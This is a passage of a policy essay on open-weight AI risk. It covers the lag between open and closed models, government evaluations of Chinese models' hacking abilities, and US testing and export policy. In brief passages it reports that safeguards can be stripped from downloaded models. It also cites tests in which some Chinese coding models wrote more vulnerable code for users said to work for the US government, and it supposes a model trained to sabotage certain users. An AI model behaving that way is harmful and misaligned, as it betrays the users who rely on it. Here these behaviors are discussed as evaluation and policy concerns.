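Because the baseline keeps rising, researchers also need a starting point that stays fixed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses one for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, such as ransomware against a small business, the baseline is a world in which attackers get no significant benefit from AI. The researchers then estimate how much the risk grows if all the attackers use AI fully. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes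 how to set the baseline from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgment. Many of the inputs are still guesses by experts, but a fixed baseline would show when many small increases in risk add up to a large one.

Worst-case tests would be more convincing if outsiders ran them and published how much time and computing power they used. They could repeat the tests on the same weights a year later with newer methods. If a model that looked harmless at release had become dangerous by then, other developers would know how large a safety margin to leave. The outsiders could also try to restore the knowledge missing from a filtered model and report the resources they needed.

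The last gap is evidence of actual misuse. Developers can't see what people do with downloaded weights, and Tse and colleagues found that marks meant to make a model's copies traceable are harder to sustain for open models than for closed ones. Police and other investigators are better placed to gather this evidence. In each case involving AI, they could record which model the offender used, whether anyone had altered it, and whether an older tool would have worked as well. They could start with sexual abuse imagery, where there are already enough cases.

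## Whether monitoring can give warning in time

By the time investigators can measure how people misuse an open model, nobody can withdraw it. NTIA's advice to monitor open models rather than restrict them therefore depends on the government seeing a danger in closed models and acting on it before open models pose the same danger.

### What commenters said about the runway

Officials can't use all of this interval, which NTIA called the policymaking runway, to put a response into effect. They first have to test the closed model, agree that the result is dangerous and choose a response. If this takes five months of a six-month runway, they have one month left. They gain time when a company lets them test a model before its release, because estimates of the runway usually start from the release date.

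Commenters gave NTIA only rough figures for how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. In an endnote, NTIA quoted a letter with three examples. GPT-J, an open model, took about 28 months to approach the performance of OpenAI's GPT-2. Meta's Llama 2 took about eight months to rival GPT-3.5, and Falcon-180B, from an institute in Abu Dhabi, took about ten months to exceed it. The letter's writer concluded that the gap was closing, but two of the three examples use GPT-3.5 as the comparison, so the trend rests on only two closed models.

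Meta told NTIA that nobody could estimate in general how long open models take to match closed ones, because the lag depends on too many variables, including developers' business models. Hugging Face said estimates would change with what people want a model to do. Later measurements have supported Hugging Face's view, since the lag depends heavily on what researchers test.

### Current estimates and how researchers made them

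In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch compared models using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than the highest-scoring open model available that day. To allow for chance, it resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.

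This test is generous, and the average lag grows to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and Epoch gave it a score of 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). However, Epoch's range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the generous test could treat it as level with Gemini 3 Pro or an even later model. The generous test is better for early warning because officials need to know when an open model may have a dangerous ability, even if they can't yet be sure.

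Epoch gave two reasons why its figure may be too low. Companies don't always release their most capable closed models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more for public ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which AISI became in 2025, found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 75.3% on a public programming benchmark, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.5. On a programming benchmark that CAISI had never published, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. The private benchmark may be harder, but comparing the two models only on public benchmarks would have made them look much closer.

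In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute compared the hacking ability of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of older closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

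UK AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks without human help. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. The institute therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025.

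That range describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking in its time. UK AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had few networks and they lacked active defenders. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to draw out their full abilities.

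Other measurements show longer lags. A test that CAISI ran in April 2026 put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). An October 2026 estimate puts GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind on hacking (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*).

| Source | What it measured | Lag of open models |
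|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter test) |
| Digital Watch on CAISI's evaluation | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months in general, 4 on hacking |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
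| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The rows use different tests and open models, so they don't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, criticized CAISI and Epoch for testing models in simple, standardized set-ups instead of the programming tools that developers train them to use. A serious attacker would choose the better tools, and the gap might be larger or smaller with them.

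### A consultation longer than the runway

NTIA published its report on open weights nine months after Biden's order and 155 days after its request for comment. Both periods are longer than Epoch's four months, and nine months is longer than every lag in the table.

If NTIA had asked for comments on 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and worked at the same pace, it would have reported on 10 July. On 16 June, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which both UK AISI and CAISI found comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking. NTIA's advice would have come 24 days after that release, and someone would still have had to turn it into policy.

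The comparison is a little unfair because NTIA was answering a much broader question than whether one ability is dangerous. Its plan to set thresholds and responses in advance was also meant to save time later. Export controls or new rules for DNA laboratories could still take months to write, so the preparation would have to include drafting them. It is unclear whether any agency has prepared such plans for open weights.

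### From AISI to CAISI

NTIA had expected AISI to test leading models before and after release. This work continued after AISI was renamed CAISI in 2025. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which also supported open models, CAISI was to evaluate the most capable systems for national security risks, as Hansen reported for MeriTalk.

In February 2026, NIST looked for companies that could host open-weight models for CAISI's tests. According to Hansen, a supplier would have to get a newly released model running quickly, show that it ran correctly, handle sudden increases in use, and keep no record of what the testers typed. NIST wanted replies by 10 March and expected to award a contract by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. The search suggests that CAISI took open models seriously but lacked some of the means to test them promptly. It is not clear whether NIST awarded the contract.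 For its GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers.

CAISI dated that evaluation 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai published the weights. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release but was well behind the best closed US models. One test measured how far a model could get in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

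GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without an obviously criminal purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models did. CAISI warned that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards. But CAISI didn't test a copy of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, so the safeguard scores measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts.

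CAISI gave earlier notice of Kimi K3, Moonshot's next model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before its deadline for publishing the weights. According to TechInformed, UK AISI and CAISI judged K3 able to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once someone had given it initial access and told it to attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping. On the 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models.

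This was roughly what NTIA had wanted from the monitors, but four days would have been enough time only if a response had already been prepared. The published evaluations then stopped. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained in a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August that CAISI was no longer publishing its results on Chinese models.

The center's position had weakened further by November, when AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* reported that it had no permanent leader. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center had also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of UK AISI's. Two former officials told AP anonymously that the center's staff had recently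 been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference with the center's findings, while others thought that closeness to the President might bring it more money and influence.

The government built part of what NTIA recommended. CAISI showed in July 2026 that it could compare open and closed models within weeks, and it may still be doing so in private. But if it doesn't share the dangers it finds, defenders outside government can't prepare for them.

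### The voluntary framework of 2026

The Trump administration cancelled the requirement that developers share safety test results with the government, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Officials now depend on companies to volunteer their closed models for testing.

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order outlining a voluntary program for companies to submit their most advanced models for review. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the program's framework. It did not release the document or say what the framework would measure or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a way to test the hacking abilities of advanced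 US models. If the framework tests nothing else, it will give no warning about biological weapons.

On 4 August, officials reportedly told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that the framework would not cover open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story, cited people familiar with the matter. CNN's *Open vs. closed* also relied on unnamed sources and added that the exclusion applied "at least for now". Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same decision in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. The three accounts agree, but they may all come from a few people who attended one private meeting.

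No official text confirms the exclusion. The White House did not respond to CNN's request for comment. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said publicly that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, which is consistent with the reports but does not confirm them. The sources described the exclusion as provisional, so it may no longer hold.

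The exclusion does limited damage to early warning because the framework still covers the closed models on which NTIA's plan relied. CAISI can also test an open model without the developer's permission once the weights are public. But NTIA also wanted some open models tested before release. Without such tests, officials may learn only after an open model's release that it has caught up, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

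### Why closed models may give enough warning

UK AISI has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023, and closed models have always had the strongest. As long as this remains true, officials who test the best closed models will see most new hacking abilities before they appear in downloadable weights.

Mythos Preview shows how monitoring can give warning in time. Anthropic warned in April 2026 that the model was adept at finding software flaws, and strictly limited its release. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Three months later Kimi K3, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* called a new benchmark for open-weight models, was still far behind on a simulated attack. Defenders therefore had at least three months to repair their systems before facing an equally capable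 open model.

Governments used some of this time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to invest in basic security and in defenses that use AI. The US administration sped up its work on AI security after Anthropic's warning. It also placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and lifted them after the company added safeguards, according to a video caption in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026). The US government can therefore act quickly on a particular closed model. A similar arrangement would achieve little with open weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

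### Why they may not

An average lag does not reliably predict how long open models will take to match the next closed model. UK AISI cautioned that its results do not predict whether open models will reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An open developer might take a year to match them, or might do it in two months with a shortcut such as distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Distillation is easier when the closed model is on sale to everyone, so a company that restricts access to a dangerous model may also delay the release of open models that match it.

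Some open models have no closed model ahead of them to serve as a warning. This may be true of specialized tools such as Evo, the open DNA model that worried commenters in 2024. Epoch's index covers general ability, and UK AISI said not to draw conclusions about other fields from its hacking results, so officials can't use either estimate to judge how much warning they would have in biology.

Tests of closed models also can't reveal a fault found only in one open model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found, in a report of 20 November 2026 on Chinese open-weight models, that their behavior and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. If a developer trained a model to write insecure code for certain users, no test of Claude or GPT would show it. This is a good reason to examine open models themselves, but it isn't an objection to the runway, which concerns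 how capable models are.

The more serious doubt is whether anyone will act on a warning. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. By then, governments had known for six months that leading closed models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws. An early warning about this ability is useful only if software makers deliver fixes sooner after writing them, and testing closed models cannot make them do so.

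Britain also needs access to American models to produce its own warnings. The Trump administration asked US developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release, then reversed the request in October, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, which cited the *Telegraph*. If the request had stood, the public would have had even less notice of what open models may soon be able to do, because CAISI no longer publishes.

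On present evidence, closed models give useful warning of the general and hacking abilities that open models will later have, usually several months ahead. It is much less certain that they do so for biology, or that governments can use the warning to put protections in place before open models catch up.

### A record of warnings and responses

A public log could settle much of this. For each dangerous ability, it would need to contain:

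1. a threshold that officials set in advance
2. the date a closed model first crossed it, and the date officials found out
3. what they did in response, and when it took effect
4. the date an open model crossed the same threshold
5. any change in the harm afterward

The log would also have to include failures. If open models often crossed a threshold before any closed model had, tests of closed models would give poor warning, and the government would need to test open models before release. If warnings were usually early but responses late, more testing would achieve little, and money would be better spent on preparing responses. Early warnings followed by timely responses that reduced harm would support NTIA's approach. A few such cases would not be enough, because one model might have been handled well only because there was unusually long to respond.

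Outsiders can already fill in part of one entry. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, and the comparable GLM-5.2 followed 131 days later. But nobody had announced a threshold beforehand, and CAISI's evaluation came after the weights were public, so the entry shows how much time there was to prepare, but not whether anyone used it.

Mythos Preview would make a better entry because the warning was public and governments responded. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open model of similar hacking ability would have been due between August and November 2026. Completing the entry requires finding out when such a model arrived and how many vulnerable systems had been repaired by then.

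## Whether US limits would work when other countries release weights

GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3, the open models that worried evaluators in 2026, all come from China, where a US limit on publishing weights would not apply. But the geopolitical argument in the 2024 inquiry was mostly about other countries downloading weights that American companies publish.

### The dispute in 2024

One side argued that American open models weaken US export controls on advanced chips, because a rival that downloads a trained model doesn't need the computing power to train one. That is only partly true, because serving a large model to many users also takes a lot of chips. NTIA added that a rival's armed forces could run open models where network connections are poor, for tasks such as recognizing targets, without the American developer knowing.

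Opponents argued that limits would reduce US influence because other countries might then adopt a rival's models. NTIA expected wide use of American open models to help the United States shape global norms for AI, and it named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland among the economies that actively support open models.

The agency also saw a practical problem for any country that bans open weights on its own. People could still download them from foreign websites, so the government would have to block those sites to enforce the ban, which would split the internet into zones with different rules. But governments that want to regulate AI may copy existing rules, so stricter jurisdictions might have the advantage in setting international standards.

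Both sides assumed that American open models were ahead of most foreign models, as NTIA believed in mid-2024. If so, a rival saves considerable effort by downloading an American model, and a foreign start-up has good reason to choose one. If foreign open models are better, rivals gain much less from American weights, and fewer users choose them even without restrictions.

### Chinese models take the lead

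Congress heard different estimates of the US lead over Chinese developers. In April 2025, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, the Select Committee on China put the lead closer to three months than to the often-cited 18. Fist, of the think tank Institute for Progress, testified that month that DeepSeek V3 was roughly equal to a Claude model that had reportedly finished training about eight months earlier. A year later, Mahmood (2026) cited an Epoch AI estimate that the lead had averaged seven months since 2023.

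These estimates compare Chinese models with the best American ones, which are mostly closed. The change was clearer among open models. According to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories since 2025. In mid-July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked fourth among all models on one widely used index, behind only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights, but the best model already available to download, GLM-5.2, was also Chinese.

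In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee went further, writing that the assumption of a safe six-month gap "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. It cited the newest open model from Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. An American developer had reported in September that this model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview five months earlier. Five months is only slightly less than six and is within UK AISI's range of four to seven, so the gap may not have changed much. However, the models that open developers match after that delay can now be more dangerous.

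People disagree about why the United States fell behind in open models. *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, a Mint article by writers from Andreessen Horowitz, argues that American policymakers are to blame because they spent two crucial years treating open-source AI as a threat. It cites proposals such as California's SB 1047, which it says would have made open developers monitor what others did with their models. Fear of future rules may well have discouraged some releases, but no federal limit took effect, and there are simpler explanations. For example, Meta warned in 2024 that a company that spends more than $1 billion on training a model may have no business reason to give it away.

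The United States lost its lead in open models without restricting them. This weakens the claim that limits would be the reason users switch to foreign models, though limits could still make the loss worse.

The argument from chip controls has also weakened, because rivals have another way to obtain American capabilities. The House Homeland Security Committee wrote that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. The Straits Times reported that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this and of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. If he is right, keeping weights private slows a rival less than commenters assumed in 2024, although the rival still needs chips.

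### How much Americans use Chinese models

The Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese open models. They concluded that companies already use these models widely, but that much of the use is hard to track.

OpenRouter is an American service that passes customers' requests to whichever AI model they choose. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of OpenRouter's token requests from the United States (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Chinese models therefore received between 30% and 60% of these requests. Omni's *Kina dominerar redan på stor AI-plattform i USA*, citing Bloomberg, puts the Chinese share of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter above 60%, so the two accounts probably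 cover different customers or dates.

Both available reports show use of Chinese AI models rising steeply. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that they averaged 11% of OpenRouter's traffic in 2025 and exceeded 30% every week from 8 February 2026. Exame's *Como a IA barata da China tomou conta das empresas* (2026) reports that their share among companies in the United States, Europe and developing countries rose from 6–13% in February to 57–67% in mid-September. The February figures conflict, presumably because they count different traffic.

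OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily. If they move to Chinese ones, that is good evidence that the models are competitive for the work these customers do. It is much weaker evidence about American AI use as a whole, for several reasons:

- A company that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't appear in the data. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites spending records from the payments company Ramp, in which only 6.1% of businesses that bought AI in July paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models.
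- A company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers doesn't appear either. The House report warned that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models for this reason.
- Some Chinese models reach users under another name. Anysphere built the coding model in its Cursor product on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.
- Tokens measure the amount of text, which says little about its value. A cheap model attracts bulk work.

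The first of these makes the Chinese share look too large and the next two make it look too small, but nobody knows which effect is bigger.

The last point matters because, according to Uren, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If 60% of tokens went to open models and 40% to closed models at 30 times the price, customers would spend $1,200 on closed models for every $60 on open ones, and open models would earn less than 5% of the money. Real price differences are often smaller, but Mozilla's worldwide estimate shows the same pattern. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) reports that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4% of the revenue.

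Downloads were more evenly split. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face and American models for 36.5%, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. But download counts don't measure use, because someone may download a model and never use it, or serve thousands of customers from a single copy.

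The committees also questioned three companies. Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash had approved several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, used Kimi. All three said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Their answers show why a company might choose a Chinese model, but not how many companies do, because the committees picked these three partly for their known use of such models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor has since told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, also makes a competing family of models, which may be another reason.

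### Promoting American open models

President Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan adopted much of the argument about influence. The administration reasoned that open models could become global standards in business and research, so the leading ones should be American. The plan left developers to decide whether to release their models openly. It went further than NTIA's 2024 advice, which had supported openness mainly as a policy to follow while the government monitored the risks.

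The Energy Department began its own effort in August 2026. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) describes a family of open models for scientific work in fields such as biology, materials and fusion. The department is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with the American company Arcee, and invited outsiders to contribute models, data or help with fine-tuning. There is good reason to fund a model that laboratories can share, adapt and use to repeat one another's results, but a scientific model is unlikely to win back companies that use Qwen for customer service.

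The House committees proposed a national program to help American open developers compete commercially. It would give them public computing power, shared testing facilities, government customers and lawful access to leading American models for training. That access would in effect let them distill those models. Uren supported the plan but expected OpenAI and Anthropic to object strongly, because it would help competitors copy their work.

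The Manhattan Institute suggested paying the closed developers in a different currency. They want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including distillation. Under the institute's proposal, a company that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The argument has three steps:

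1. Businesses hesitate to build on American open models because releases are occasional and voluntary.
2. A schedule would let them plan, and competition among the companies that host the models would keep prices close to the cost of computing.
3. The developers would get something valuable in return, so the government would not have to force them.

The institute conceded that few models would be suitable, since each must be better than the Chinese alternatives, safe to publish and no threat to its developer's intellectual property. There may sometimes be none. If Chinese open models trail the best closed ones by about six months, an American release would have to trail by less than that to beat them. In late 2026, that could mean publishing a model better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release.

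*How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, proposed solving this by removing dangerous capabilities from models before release. Filtering training data might remove knowledge of pathogens, but it is less suited to removing hacking skills.

### Restricting Chinese models

The House report also recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that the government would prohibit spending cybersecurity grants on them. An order already bars DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems.

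The House Homeland Security Committee compared Chinese models to the telecommunications equipment of Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. A downloaded model differs because it keeps working even if its developer stops supporting foreign customers, so a company that relies on one mainly risks losing the next version. The Homeland Security Committee noted that some new Chinese licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

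Some evidence supports the security concern. The Manhattan Institute cites tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which three out of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. But it concedes that there is no public evidence that a state has planted a hidden fault in a Chinese model. Uren found the House report vague about specific risks, and thought companies should guard against hidden faults in any model, wherever it comes from.

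In Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argued that companies and utilities will ignore security to save money. If he is right, that is a reason for rules rather than advice. Critics of a general ban say it would mostly hurt Americans. A commentator in Fortune (2026) called it "a tariff on your own developers", though he accepted caution in sensitive government and defense work. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* likewise acknowledged that the use of Chinese models in certain infrastructure deserves discussion. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, two analysts preferred procurement rules to an outright ban, partly because of the First Amendment.

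Procurement rules of this kind seem reasonable, but they are no substitute for limits on publication. They could protect a federal agency from a faulty model, but not from a criminal who downloads the same model to attack the agency. The recommendations may also lack sponsors. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so the two Republican chairmen behind the report are due to lose their posts in January.

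### Testing open and closed models alike

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety reviews of both open and closed models after President Trump's June 2026 order set up only voluntary ones (Lau, Frame and Lennett 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The principle is that a rule should depend on what a model can do, regardless of who made it or how they distribute it. Anthropic has said it supports open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

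The administration disagreed. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a conference that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta were among the companies that signed an open letter in July supporting open weights, but Anthropic did not sign. The letter does not specify which weights are safe to publish, which is the question Amodei wanted tests to answer. Amodei's proposal would also suit a company that sells closed models, since an open developer has fewer ways to make a dangerous model pass the tests.

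Jurisdiction is a harder problem, because, as Krikorian points out, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and the French company Mistral are mostly outside US control. The United States could not require them to have their models tested before release, but it could test the models afterward and forbid American companies to host any that failed. A hosting ban would have some effect on the largest models, because very few people own the hardware to run Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. But a determined attacker could rent servers abroad, and smaller models run on a laptop.

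### Whether foreign supply defeats the case for limits

The simplest objection to a US limit is that a criminal who can't download an American model will download a Chinese one. In a likely example that no US limit on weights would have prevented, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over several days in September and October 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

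How far the objection reaches depends on how the American model compares with the foreign ones:

| Best foreign open model | A limit in the United States alone | A limit that foreign suppliers share |
|---|---|---|
| Equally dangerous | Hardly reduces misuse; American developers lose users | Comes too late for this ability, but could cover the next one |
| About six months behind | Gives defenders up to six months | Gives defenders time for as long as every supplier complies |
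| Far behind | Gives defenders much longer | Adds little until a foreign developer gets close |

A US-only limit therefore isn't justified for any model that adds nothing to what foreign developers have published. This conclusion applies NTIA's marginal-risk test across borders. A limit could still be justified for a model that is well ahead of foreign ones in a dangerous ability, because it would allow time to prepare before they catch up. Six months may be enough to fix a lot of software, but is probably too little to develop and distribute a vaccine.

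Such a limit would rarely matter at present, because the leading American companies keep their best models closed. That could change if the promotion policies succeed. An American open model that beats every Chinese one would restore the situation NTIA described in 2024, in which releasing the model would increase American influence but also risk giving rivals and criminals something new. A government that pays for such models should therefore decide beforehand which results would stop it from publishing one.

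An international agreement would remove more of the objection, but it would be hard to reach. A country whose closed models are behind can gain users by giving its weights away, so it has less to lose from openness than the leader does. China's President Xi Jinping publicly championed open-source AI in July 2026. The agreement would also need to cover France and every other country with a capable developer, because any one of them could put weights online.

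An agreement would be easier than it first appears because few developers can train a leading model, so it would not have to bind many, and because a company's open release of weights is much easier to detect than a secret training run. Inspectors would still struggle with anonymous leaks, and nobody could undo a violation.

China may also have its own reasons to restrict weights. Its Commerce Ministry has reportedly considered curbs on foreign downloads, with no safety motive mentioned in the reports. The two governments could still agree on some limits even if they want them for different reasons. American negotiators would have more to offer if the US government had the legal power to restrain US developers, even if it never used that power unilaterally.

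### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be how long the best foreign open model takes to match the best American model in each dangerous ability. Researchers have measured this lag well only for hacking, so nobody knows whether a US limit on a biological design tool would protect people for a week or for years.

The effect of a US limit also depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American technology. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through foreign data centers. If the lag grows after the rule takes effect and American companies get better at blocking distillation, the United States has some control over foreign supply, and a limit would gain more time. If the lag stays the same, that control is weak. Researchers would have to allow for other changes over the same period,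 such as better Chinese chips.

The claim that limits drive users to foreign models has had one rough test. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public. GLM-5.2 came out soon afterward and, according to the Hindustan Times, overtook Anthropic on OpenRouter at a sixth of the price. Customers seem to have switched because of the withdrawal, though GLM-5.2 was new and cheap and might have attracted many of them anyway. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month, so OpenRouter could check how many of these customers returned to Anthropic. If most did, a short restriction does little lasting damage to American influence. Fable was a closed model, though, and companies that have built products on downloaded weights may take longer to switch in either direction.

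Finally, Beijing's own decisions may help show whether US limits would work. If Chinese developers keep publishing their best weights even after those models can carry out serious attacks unaided, a US-only limit will rarely protect people for more than a few months. If Beijing starts to withhold the most dangerous weights, the same limit would protect people for longer, and under an agreement both governments would mostly continue what they were already doing.
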